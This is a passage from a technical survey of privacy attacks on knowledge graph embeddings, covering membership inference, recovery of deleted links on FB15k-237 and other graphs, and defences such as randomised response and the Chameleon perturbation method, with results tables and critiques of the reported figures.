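Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of attack on four embedding methods and three datasets in *Membership Inference Attacks on Knowledge Graphs*. They used transfer attacks, attacks based on the model's prediction error, and attacks based on whether its prediction was correct. Attacks based on prediction error rely on models' tendency to fit their training triples better than new ones. Wang and colleagues report that the attacks easily exposed private information. In *Exposed by Design*, Harrouche, Alborch and Önen (2026) cite later work by Hu and colleagues in which attacks on embeddings trained jointly by several organisations had success rates above 83%.

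These results matter for defences that alter only a model's posteriors. Methods like TransE score triples and do not output class probabilities for nodes, so an owner who shares the embeddings has no posteriors to alter.

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) studies attacks that infer attributes rather than links. The two problems overlap when the graph stores an attribute as a link, such as one between a patient and a disease.

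### Recovering relations that the owner deleted

The owner of a knowledge graph may delete its sensitive links and publish the rest. In *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026) test whether an attacker can recover the deleted links from the published graph alone. They use FB15k-237, a graph of general knowledge with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. In their main example, the attacker knows the genres of 70% of the films and tries to infer the genres of the other 30%.

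The more realistic of their two attacks works as follows. The attacker:

1. trains TransE on the published graph and finds relations with vectors similar to that of the hidden relation
2. uses these relations to list entities that are probably films and entities that are probably genres
3. trains a classifier on the known genres, using the number of links at each end, the number of links of particular types, and how many neighbours the two ends share
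4. ranks the possible genres for each film that has none listed

The next table gives the share of entities for which the attack ranked a correct answer first. It also gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the position of the first correct answer.

| Hidden relation | Entities tested | Correct answer ranked first | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| film and genre | 563 | 74% | 0.83 |
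| award and nominee | 112 | 46% | 0.56 |
| specialisation of a profession | 3 | 0% | 0.07 |

The attack ranks a correct genre first for up to 74% of films. The paper describes this as recovering up to 74% of hidden links, but a film can have several genres and the attack needs to rank only one of them first, so the figure is a share of films rather than of links.

Some of this success may come from guessing popular genres. The attack's first guess was correct for 92% of films in the quarter with the most popular genres, but for only 43% in the quarter with the least popular ones. Judging by the test set, there are about 1,900 films in total, and the paper reports 850 links to Drama. If all of those links come from films, answering "drama" every time would be correct for about 45% of films. The paper compares the attack with random guessing, which is much easier to beat.

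Their other attack has an AUC of 0.999 and an average precision of 0.949 on films and genres. It covers only pairs that already have some direct link in the published graph, so it excludes hidden pairs that no other link joins. Most of the pairs it covers are obviously not a film and a genre. The ranking test is closer to what an attacker would face.

Deletion corresponds to ε = 0 for the hidden link, as in the unlearning tests by D'Angelo and colleagues, provided the choice of what to delete doesn't depend on that link. The attacker still succeeds by using other links that tend to occur with the hidden one. Deleting the diagnoses of only a few patients could also draw attention to them, because the attack looks for entities that seem to be missing an expected link.

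### Defending the published graph

Harrouche and colleagues tested three attacks on FB15k-237, NELL-995 (about 75,000 nodes from facts collected on the web) and Health-KG (about a million nodes from biomedical data). The attacker knows 20% of the triples for each target relation and sees the rest of the public graph, but has no embeddings or names.

- One attack infers whether a node has any hidden link of a given type. It uses the number of links leaving the node and how many different types they have. The area under its precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) was above 0.90 on all three graphs.
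- A second attack tries to identify the other end of the hidden link and reached an MRR of up to 0.80.
- The third tries to recover links of many types at once by finding 120 similar nodes and copying their known links. Its PR-AUC was between 0.481 and 0.585.

They then altered the public links to make the attacks harder. In their version of randomised response, the owner replaces each existing link with a random new one with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This does not provide the edge differential privacy they claim, because at ε = 1 about 73% of the published links are still real, compared with about 0.4% under true randomised response on Cora. Even so, at ε = 0.1 the graph kept only 7% to 11% of its usefulness, measured by how well a model could predict links from it.

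Grouping nodes so that each group's members had the same number of links gave little protection. With groups of 25, the attack that looks for any hidden link still had a PR-AUC of 73% to 83%.

The Chameleon defence targets links likely to help an attacker. It removes links between nodes with many common neighbours, adds plausible false links and swaps the types of other links.

| Share of links changed | PR-AUC for finding any hidden link | Usefulness kept |
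|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54–68% | 45–65% |
| 50% | 48–56% | 8–35% |
| 80% | 33–50% | 3–17% |

Chameleon kept more of the graph's usefulness than randomised response at similar levels of protection, but changing half the links still destroyed most of that usefulness. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the patterns that help an honest user predict a missing link also help an attacker infer a deleted one.
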